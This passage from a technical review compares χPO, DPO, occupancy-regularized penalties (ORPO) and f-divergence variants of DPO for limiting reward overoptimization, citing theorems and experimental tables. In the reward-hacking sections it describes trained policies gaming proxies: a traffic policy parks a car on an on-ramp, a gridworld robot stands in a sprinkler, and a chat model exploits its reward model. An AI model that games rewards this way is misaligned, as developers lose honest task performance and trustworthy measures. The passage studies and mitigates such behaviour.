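DPO puts about 94% of its probability on a worthless response, and its average true reward falls from 0.30 before training to 0.03. χPO puts about 26% on that response and reaches 0.36. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the safe one, which wins most of its comparisons against the other. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. Here the cause is overconfidence about responses outside the data.

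Much of this gap comes from using a β that is too small for DPO. DPO's average true reward peaks at 0.335 with β of about 0.56, and χPO's peaks at 0.373 with β of about 0.14, so χPO's advantage at n = 10 is modest when both methods are tuned. The advantage becomes clearer as n grows and the two rare responses become correspondingly rarer. The next table shows results with the best β for each method, still assuming the wrong reward function. Always giving the safe response would score 0.5.

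| n | DPO, best β | χPO, best β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.373 |
| 100 | 0.418 | 0.478 |
| 1,000 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| 10,000 | 0.490 | 0.4997 |

At n = 10, DPO's shortfall from 0.5 is 1.3 times χPO's. At n = 10,000, it is about 30 times χPO's, although both are small.

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to rule out every choice of β for DPO. On this prompt, the safe response is better than the others by only log 2/(2 log n). Exploiting this advantage requires a small β, but a small β leads DPO to the worthless response on the first prompt. DPO's loss relative to the safe response therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. DPO with an added likelihood term fails in the same way. The result concerns rates, and the amounts involved can be small. With a million comparisons, the advantage on the second prompt is only 0.025.

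The example also assumes that the procedure chooses the wrong reward function. If it chose between the two by a fair coin flip, half the time DPO would put 94% of its probability on the best response. Averaged over both outcomes at β = 0.1, DPO would score 0.50 and χPO 0.49. Pessimism here protects against the bad case but gives up some of the gain in the good one. It is more attractive if most rare responses with high estimated rewards are overrated, which is plausible when a policy can search through a huge number of responses.

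### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, the task on which Stiennon and colleagues had observed overoptimization. They took a Pythia-1B model fine-tuned on example summaries and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. They then used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the trained model's win rate as a percentage, with standard errors over three training runs.

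| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are indistinguishable at β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues consider the standard setup for DPO. With more training or a smaller β, DPO deteriorates much faster, though χPO also loses 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. The best DPO result is within the margin of error of the best χPO result, so the experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it produces a better model when both are well tuned. Huang and colleagues tested no β above 0.05, where DPO might have deteriorated less with longer training.

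Most of the runs didn't use the link in the theorem. When a response's log-probability rises by 20 nats, its density ratio is about 485 million, so the u term can make training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore used the link u^α + γ log u, with α log u limited to the range from −88 to 20, and chose α from ¼ and 1 and γ from 0.1 and 1 by a small grid search at each β. The search picked α = ¼ in five of the six settings and the chi-squared exponent, α = 1, only for the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs. They say the smaller exponent also gives a single-policy guarantee, at a slower rate in n, but they don't write out the proof. They report no comparable search for DPO.

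The modified link helps answer the objection that χPO may simply be DPO with a larger effective β. In the runs at β = 0.005, the link was u^¼ + 0.1 log u. Near u = 1 it rises only about a third as fast as DPO's logarithm, so these runs regularized small changes less than DPO does. It requires a larger reward advantage than DPO's link only when a response has become more than about 6,000 times likelier than under π_ref. Yet χPO won about half its comparisons in these runs, while DPO collapsed. This suggests the benefit came from restraining very large increases, though a DPO run matched for distance from π_ref would be a more direct test.

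### Tests on larger models

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used χPO as a baseline for their own method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged each trained model's responses to 805 prompts against those of the same model before training. At its best epoch, the χPO-trained version won 70.7% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 and 82.8% for Mistral. DPO with an added likelihood term won 69.7% and 72.4%, respectively.

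These results show that χPO can substantially improve models several times larger than Pythia-1B. They are weaker evidence of its advantage over DPO, because the comparison of best epochs leaves out plain DPO, each method ran with only one random seed, and χPO ran only with β = 0.1. Barla and colleagues' method did better than χPO, at 76.1% and 87.2%. It trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses that are likely under all of them. It is also pessimistic, but it measures uncertainty by disagreement between models instead of by rarity under π_ref.

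The χPO theorem assumes that the responses in the dataset came from π_ref, but UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4. A response can therefore be very unlikely under π_ref but common enough in the data for its reward to be well estimated, and χPO will still treat that reward as uncertain.

Barla and colleagues constructed a three-response example in which χPO fails because π_ref differs from the distribution of the data. The best response makes up 93% of the data but has a probability of only 0.00025 under π_ref, and its average reward is 0.5 higher than that of the other two. With β = 0.001, its probability can grow by a factor of at most 1 + R/β = 501, to about 12.5%, even if the reward estimates are perfect. When they set π_ref equal to the data distribution, χPO worked well and outperformed DPO. Developers who train on other models' responses could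 reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning π_ref on those responses, but the theorem requires the two distributions to be the same.

### The other assumptions

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the exact optimum of the mixed objective for the true reward. Large networks are flexible, so this may be nearly true, but the theorem doesn't cover a class that only comes close to containing the optimum. A class that contains the optimum at one β also may not contain it at another.

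*Bounded implicit rewards.* For every policy in the class, V must bound the difference in implicit reward between any two responses. At β = 0.05, the response with a density ratio of 485 million has an implicit reward of about 24 million. Clipping the loss doesn't prevent a network from representing policies with implicit rewards this large. In principle, one could remove these policies from the class, since the ideal policy isn't among them, but that would require checking every pair of responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical.

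*The range of rewards.* The bound on the loss contains e^(2R), so the data needed for a given accuracy grow as e^(4R), or about 55-fold for every unit added to R. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, when one response almost always beats another, more comparisons add little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues consider this dependence intrinsic to the model, while Barla and colleagues describe it as conjectured to be unavoidable for offline training.

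The constants are large too. Huang and colleagues give an explicit version of the bound. Even with R = V = 1, a comparator with C* = 2, only two candidate policies, 95% confidence and the best possible β, the bound exceeds 1, the entire range of the reward, until n reaches about 2.4 million. The theorem describes how errors scale, but it gives no useful guarantee for a model trained on 93,000 comparisons. In the published version of their paper, Huang and colleagues call χPO a "theoretical algorithm".

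The best β is proportional to ε/√C*, so it depends on which comparator one hopes to match. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all comparators, but the loss then grows with C* instead of √C*, so a comparator with ten times worse coverage requires a hundred times more data instead of ten. When the class of policies comes from a class of reward functions, some single β achieves the √C* rate for all comparators. Huang and colleagues don't know how to find this β from data, because it depends on the true rewards. Developers would have to choose β by evaluating trained models, as they do for DPO.

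### An explicit chi-squared penalty

The guarantee doesn't require the DPO substitution. Huang and colleagues also analyze a two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, which fits a reward model r̂ and then trains the policy to maximize

E[r̂(x, y) − β·π(y|x)/(π_ref(y|x) + η·π(y|x))].

With η = 0, this is the chi-squared penalty plus a constant. A positive η caps the penalty on any response at β/η. Without this cap, a few very large density ratios could dominate an estimate made from a limited sample of prompts. The theorem allows η up to β/(8R), so the cap is at least 8R. Making a very rare response common therefore still incurs a penalty several times larger than the maximum reward.

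The resulting bound has the same form as χPO's, with R in place of V. Developers can clip an explicit reward model to a fixed range, which is much easier than controlling the implicit rewards of every policy. This version also needs no KL term, but it requires reinforcement learning, which χPO avoids. The bound adds one term for the limited number of unlabeled prompts, which are easy to collect, and another for imperfect optimization.

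### Preferences that no reward can explain

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score explains all preferences. Real preferences can be cyclic, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Researchers who drop this assumption often look for a minimax winner, a policy that maximizes its win rate against its strongest opponent. They measure how far a policy falls short by its duality gap, which is zero for a minimax winner and grows as the policy becomes easier to exploit.

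Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can achieve a single-policy guarantee in this setting. They construct two problems that differ only in their preferences and that each have a well-covered minimax winner, with density ratios of at most 2. For any algorithm and any amount of data, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of them. Covering the winner isn't enough because whether a policy wins depends on how it fares against its rivals, and the data may contain no comparisons with the relevant ones.

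Iterative χPO is designed for this setting. It first fits a preference model to the data. In each round, it rewards a response according to the response's predicted advantage over the current policy's responses, then updates the policy to raise that reward. One penalty, chi-squared plus KL, keeps the policy near π_ref, and another keeps it near the previous round's policy. The final policy generates responses using a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

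Its duality gap is small if every opponent policy has a nearly best reply that the data cover well. This condition is stronger than single-policy concentrability but weaker than coverage of every policy. The bound trades off how well the data must cover the replies against how close those replies are to the best, and the right balance doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

### Private and corrupted labels

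Labels can also be wrong because someone tampered with them, or because developers added noise to protect the labelers' privacy. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to both problems. It keeps the link u + log u but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability of a preference and the label. The logarithmic loss can grow without limit when a confident prediction contradicts a false label, whereas the squared loss is at most 1, so a few bad labels have less influence.

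Randomized response protects privacy by flipping each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before it leaves the labeler, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Developers know this probability, so they can correct for the average effect of the flips by coding the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying them by c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, 27% of labels are flipped and c is about 2.2. The statistical part of χPO's bound grows by the factor c, so the same accuracy requires c² times as many comparisons, or about 4.7 times as many at ε = 1.

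Tampering is harder to correct because its pattern is unknown. If a fraction α of labels comes from an arbitrary source, the bound of Zhou and colleagues has an extra term proportional to √α, which doesn't shrink with more data. If the tampering happens after the privacy noise is added, the term becomes √(c·α), because correcting for the noise also magnifies the false labels. Like χPO's bound, both bounds depend on the coverage of a single comparator and assume realizability, bounded implicit rewards and data drawn from π_ref.

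## Penalties on the states and actions a policy visits

The bounds above treat each response as a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps also affects which states it reaches later, and the reward may be wrong in states that π_ref rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the trained policy and π_ref visit.

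### The occupancy measure

At each step t the agent is in a state s_t and picks an action a_t with probability π(a_t|s_t), and the environment moves to a new state. The policy's occupancy measure is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ_t γ^t·P(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so μ_π is a probability distribution. The average reward under μ_π equals the policy's total discounted reward times 1 − γ. Bounds on average error therefore carry over to tasks with many steps, with μ_π in place of π and the reference policy's occupancy measure μ_ref in place of π_ref.

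A penalty on actions instead compares π(·|s) with π_ref(·|s) in each state that the policy visits, but doesn't count changes in which states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulator in which a policy sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. One policy they plot tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The shortfall accumulates, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

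### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over states and actions drawn from μ_ref. (In this section r is a correlation, not a reward.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has lower true reward than π_ref. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximize average speed parks a car on the highway on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever.

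The definition places no limit on errors in states that π_ref never visits. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error under μ_ref is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

Let G_true and G_proxy be a policy's gains over π_ref in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under μ_ref. The main theorem is

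G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²(μ_π, μ_ref))) / r.

The first term is the measured improvement, and the second is the most of that improvement that could be illusory, given how far the policy has moved and how imperfect the correlation is. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r². The theorem requires that the policy visit only states and actions that π_ref sometimes visits.

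Multiplying out the constants gives an objective to maximize:

J(π, proxy) − λ·√χ²(μ_π, μ_ref), with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where J is the average reward under μ_π and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under μ_ref. A correlation of 0.5 gives λ = 0.87σ, and a correlation of 0.9 still gives 0.44σ. Reducing λ to 0.1σ takes a correlation of 0.995.

### No promise of improvement

The reference policy scores zero on the lower bound, so an exact optimum with the right λ has at least as much true reward as π_ref, though it may not have more. Close to π_ref, an ordinary KL or chi-squared penalty shrinks with the square of a small change in the policy, so some movement toward higher proxy reward always improves the objective. The square root of chi-squared shrinks only in proportion to the change, so the optimum can be π_ref itself.

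Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen at every correlation between 0 and 1, even when a policy exists that improves both rewards. Their construction for r = 0.5 has two prompts. The first comes up two-thirds of the time, and π_ref splits its probability equally between a good answer, with true and proxy reward both 1, and a bad answer, with true reward −1 and proxy reward 0. On the second prompt, the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1, whatever the policy does. Always giving the good answer would raise true reward by 0.67 and proxy reward by 0.33, but would incur a penalty of 0.58. A smaller shift toward the good answer reduces the gains and the penalty in proportion, so the objective favors keeping the policy at π_ref.

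Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy:

G_true ≥ r·G_proxy − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G_proxy²).

This bound is tighter, but it is positive under exactly the same condition as the original, G_proxy > √((1 − r²)·χ²). It can guarantee a larger improvement, but only where the original bound already guaranteed some.

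Both bounds also depend on r, which is defined using the unknown true reward. Like the mean squared error in the earlier bounds, r is hard to estimate from a sample when large errors are rare.

### Why penalties on actions can fail

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions can fail. Their result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of the average f-divergence between action distributions over the discounted steps. For every such penalty and every r, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but has lower true reward than π_ref.

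The construction includes a good state, with true reward 1 and proxy reward −1, and an absorbing bad state where the signs are reversed. The two rewards agree elsewhere, which produces the required correlation. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step. Suppose r = 0.5 and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. True reward falls by 0.083 and proxy reward rises by the same amount, yet the average KL between action distributions is only 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty would deter the change only if β exceeded about 250. At the λ given by the theorem, the occupancy penalty is about 0.14, which outweighs the proxy gain and so deters the change. As γ approaches 1 and exits become correspondingly rarer, the action penalty approaches zero, but the loss of true reward does not.

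The result shows that each penalty on actions fails in some environment, not that every such penalty fails in a given environment. For KL, much of the problem comes from averaging over steps. The discounted *sum* of the action KLs is never smaller than the KL between occupancy measures, because many sequences of actions can lead to the same state and merging them can only reduce a KL. In the example, the sum is 0.033 nats and the occupancy KL is 0.014. A penalty that grows with the length of the task therefore limits drift in the states, and the usual RLHF penalty is already a sum over tokens. But such a penalty also penalizes differences in action that leave the states almost unchanged.

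### The ORPO algorithm

A training program cannot compute a network's occupancy measure from a formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two measures with an algorithm they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. (It is unrelated to odds-ratio preference optimization, which is also abbreviated ORPO.) Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and π_ref, and record the states and actions that each visits.
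2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets apart. The output d(s, a) that minimizes its classification loss is log(μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a)).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the policy's own visits, and subtract (λ/√χ²)·(exp(d(s, a)) − 1) from each proxy reward.
4. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

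The adjustment in step 3 follows from the derivative of √χ². Visiting a state-action pair slightly more often raises √χ² at a rate proportional to that pair's density ratio. For an occupancy KL penalty, the program subtracts λ·d(s, a) instead.

Because exp(d) can become very large, the implementation clips the adjustment to a fixed range and drops the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates χ². Training crashed without clipping. Making the range ten times wider or narrower changed the results little, but the clipped penalty differs from the one in the theorem. In one environment, the largest possible adjustment was 0.1 and the proxy's standard deviation was 0.08, so even a state that π_ref never visits incurred only a modest penalty.

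Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation updates the discriminator too few times per round for its estimates to be accurate, and that the trained policy still visits states and actions that π_ref never does. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits and improved the policy's worst-case reward.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, a small gridworld and an RLHF task. In the gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In the RLHF task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds, with each method at its best penalty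 strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
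| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| None | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
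| *Trained on true reward* | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The evidence for penalizing occupancy is strongest in the glucose simulator. No penalty on actions improved on the reference policy there, although the search covered 14 strengths for KL. The best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty achieved only about a fifth of the corresponding improvement. In traffic, the best one did only slightly better than the penalties on actions, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than either of them.

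The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. KL on states gave the best result in the pandemic simulator and had the better median in traffic, though the spread of 22.6 there means at least one seed still hacked the reward. Among penalties on actions, KL was slightly ahead in three of the five environments, but by less than the spread between seeds. Chi-squared's clearest win is in the gridworld, although the table somewhat understates how well KL can do there. The paper's full results include a weaker KL penalty that scored 7.62 on states and 7.32 on states and actions, both still well below chi-squared's 9.17. In RLHF, the two differ by less than the spread of the KL runs.

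Liu and colleagues object that choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers wouldn't have. Every row's strength was chosen this way, so the comparison between penalties is fair, but the scores are higher than developers should expect. The chosen values also fit the theory poorly. In all four simulated environments, the chi-squared occupancy penalty worked best at λ = 0.2σ, but the formula gives that value only for a correlation of 0.98. If the actual correlations were lower, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the policies that did best.

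### From chatbots to agents

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, an occupancy penalty equals the ordinary policy penalty for every f-divergence. The state is the prompt, and the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so the prompt's probability cancels from μ_π/μ_ref and leaves the ordinary density ratio. The RLHF column therefore has no separate occupancy results.

One can also treat each token as an action. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and describes post-training as changing which states a model visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL still equals the discounted sum of the action KLs, since exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Chi-squared divergences do not add up this way. In the earlier example with 500 shifted word choices, the chi-squared divergences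 of the individual choices sum to 20, but the divergence of the whole response is about 330 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge once language models train on multi-turn conversations or with tools. For KL, this depends on what counts as a state, and if the state is the whole transcript, the penalties remain equal over many turns. Each state still has only one possible history, and although a user's replies may be random, their probabilities given the transcript so far are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) relies on a special case in which running a program always gives the same output, so the probability of a transcript is just the probability of the model's own tokens.

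A penalty on visited states and actions differs from a penalty on whole transcripts when different transcripts count as the same state. For a coding agent, the state could be the contents of the files it has changed. Two transcripts that explain the work differently but leave identical files would then incur no penalty for the difference, which would ease the objection that chi-squared forbids harmless changes of style. But someone has to choose what the state includes, and the penalty would miss any harm left out of it. Training would also need a discriminator to estimate how much more often the policy visits a state than the reference model does, because token probabilities no longer give that ratio directly.

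*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies an occupancy KL penalty to language agents, treating whole transcripts as states. The environment's probabilities cancel from its loss, DMPO, leaving DPO's log-ratio for each action, with a weight that declines over the task. In a ten-step task with γ = 0.9, the weight is 1 for the first action, 0.37 for the sixth and 0.06 for the last. The derivation assumes that a policy can reach any occupancy measure. This doesn't hold in general when states are transcripts, and Shi and colleagues describe the loss as an approximation.

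The DMPO experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, trained on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. With noisy training data and three seeds, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lost on familiar household tasks with both models, once by 0.041. These scores measure task success, so they don't show whether the penalty prevents an agent from exploiting a flawed reward.

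Reward hacking also occurs in multi-turn training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained in conversations with a simulated user earned steadily higher reward-model scores, while its results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Some of the ways it exploited the reward model, such as asking several questions at once, also appeared in single-turn training.

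### When no penalty strength works

Even a perfectly estimated occupancy penalty may not separate good changes from bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained three policies: a safe one trained only in a version without the exploit, a hacking one trained on the flawed reward, and an intended one trained on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its observed reward minus λ times its divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any λ > 0 would rank the intended policy first.

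If the hacking policy earns more observed reward than the intended one, such a λ exists only when the hacking policy is also farther from the safe policy and the intended policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence. Suppose the intended policy gains 4 at a divergence of 2 and the hacking policy gains 20 at a divergence of 5. The hacking policy stays ahead for any λ below 2, and a larger λ puts the intended policy below the safe one.

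The table gives the percentage of seeds for which some λ worked. The learned agents always take the action with the highest estimated value, so the test first added randomness, either by making higher-valued actions more likely (soft) or by taking a random action 5% of the time.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
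| Soft | √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable λ existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and the value needed could differ between those cases. The exact percentages depend heavily on how the test added randomness, so they deserve little weight. In Box Moving, for example, the same agents went from 0% to 60%.

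The test also ranks only three fixed policies, whereas training could find one in between that improves on the safe policy without hacking. Training with ORPO did find a better policy in the similar tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues. They had trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so it was already close to the intended behavior. That made it an easier starting point than the safe policy in the test by Opryshko and colleagues, which was further from the intended behavior.

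The condition applies equally outside gridworlds, including to a reverse KL penalty on a chatbot's responses. As with a chi-squared limit, the difficulty is greatest for skills that π_ref almost never shows, especially when a shortcut to the same reward is closer to π_ref's existing behavior.

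## Other f-divergences in direct preference optimization

χPO puts one particular function in place of DPO's logarithm. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues asked which divergences allow such a replacement at all. Their method, f-DPO, covers Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and the α family. Later losses let the regularization vary between responses, or use a divergence for something other than the penalty.

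### Removing the normalizing constant

For a fixed prompt, f-DPO starts from a constrained problem:

maximize E[r] − β·D_f(π, π_ref), subject to Σ_y π(y|x) = 1 and π(y|x) ≥ 0 for every y.

By analogy with reverse KL, one might write the solution as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalizing constant Z(x). Solving for the reward then gives

r(x, y) = β·f′(u·Z(x)).

Under reverse KL, the logarithm turns the product u·Z(x) into a sum, so Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Under forward KL, the reward would be −β/(u·Z(x)). Here Z(x) multiplies the part that depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel, and training would have to estimate it for every prompt.

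The obstacle comes from the analogy. Dividing by a constant gives the true optimum only for reverse KL. For other divergences the constant enters differently, as the optimality conditions show. Give the sum constraint a multiplier λ, and give each constraint π(y|x) ≥ 0 its own multiplier a(y) ≥ 0. At the optimum,

r(x, y) = β·f′(u) + λ − a(y), and a(y)·π(y|x) = 0.

The multiplier λ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels. The multiplier a(y) varies between responses and would not cancel, but it can be positive only for a response with zero probability. If f′(u) falls to −∞ as u approaches zero, the optimum contains no such response, because returning a sliver of probability to it would improve the objective at an unlimited rate. Every a(y) is then zero, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss:

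L = −E[log σ(β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l))],

where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The theorem also assumes that f′ is invertible and that π_ref gives every response some probability.

Pure chi-squared fails because its f′ is finite at zero, which is why χPO adds a KL term. Total variation has the same problem. Its f′ also takes only two values, so the loss would have zero gradient almost everywhere.

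Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that if f is smooth and its slope has a limit at zero, the substitution works if and only if that limit is −∞. The function f doesn't have to be convex.

### Four losses compared

The margin, the difference inside σ, is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The last column gives the margin when the preferred response has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely.

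| Divergence | Loss for one pair | Margin at u_w = 2, u_l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −log σ(β·log u_w − β·log u_l) | 1.39β |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log σ(β·log(2u_w/(1 + u_w)) − β·log(2u_l/(1 + u_l))) | 0.69β |
| α = ½ | −log σ(2β/√u_l − 2β/√u_w) | 1.41β |
| Forward KL | −log σ(β/u_l − β/u_w) | 1.50β |

For such small changes, the losses are similar, apart from a factor of two for Jensen–Shannon. They differ more as the rejected response becomes rare. The next table keeps the preferred response at u_w = 1, sets β = 0.1, and gives the model's predicted chance that the preferred response wins.

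| Divergence | u_l = 0.1 | u_l = 0.01 | u_l = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54% | 60% | 65% |
| α = ½ | 61% | 86% | 99.8% |
| Forward KL | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

All four margins grow without limit as u_l goes to zero, but at very different rates. Under reverse KL, the gradient still pushes the rejected response's log-probability down with two-thirds of its initial strength when the response is a thousand times rarer. Under forward KL, the push is almost six times its initial strength when the response is ten times rarer, and about 1% of its initial strength when the response is a hundred times rarer.

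Over a long response, a hundredfold drop is a small change. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the density ratio is already 0.006. At β = 0.1, the forward KL loss then treats the pair as settled, while DPO predicts a 63% chance of winning and keeps training. The preferred response can't make up the difference, because raising its probability from u_w = 1 adds at most β to the forward KL margin, however far it rises. (The limit is 2β for α = ½ and 0.69β for Jensen–Shannon.)

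If π_ref splits its probability equally between two responses whose rewards differ by 1, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the worse response a probability of 0.005% under reverse KL, 0.002% under Jensen–Shannon, 1.5% under the α-divergence with α = ½, and 4.8% under forward KL. At equal β, a policy trained with forward KL should therefore stay more diverse and learn less from the preferences.

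### Results on Anthropic HH

Wang and colleagues found this in 2023. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Accuracy measures agreement with the human preferences. Self-BLEU measures overlap between samples, so lower values mean more diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are not repeats.

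| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Jensen–Shannon is hardly distinguishable from reverse KL. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL differ by one pair, and each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. Jensen–Shannon's small advantage in diversity is also inconsistent, since its distinct-2 was slightly below that of reverse KL at a sampling temperature of 1.4. The drop to forward KL is too large to be noise.

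The table doesn't show that forward KL offers a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity. Wang and colleagues took their training configuration from the original DPO work and don't report tuning β separately for each divergence. Reverse KL with a larger β would also have stayed closer to π_ref, probably with higher entropy and lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have been more or less accurate than forward KL at the same entropy.

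Accuracy on pairs is also an imperfect measure of text quality. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it ranked the Jensen–Shannon model above the reverse KL model. It also ranked Jensen–Shannon above α-divergence, and α-divergence slightly above forward KL. A winning answer could still be poor. In one published example, the Jensen–Shannon model beats a model trained with PPO even though it answers a biology question by repeating a sentence about ribosomes until the excerpt ends.

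### The calibration bound

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that the errors of two policies can't differ by much if the policies are close. For KL, the bound is

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E[2·√(2·KL(π₁‖π₂))],

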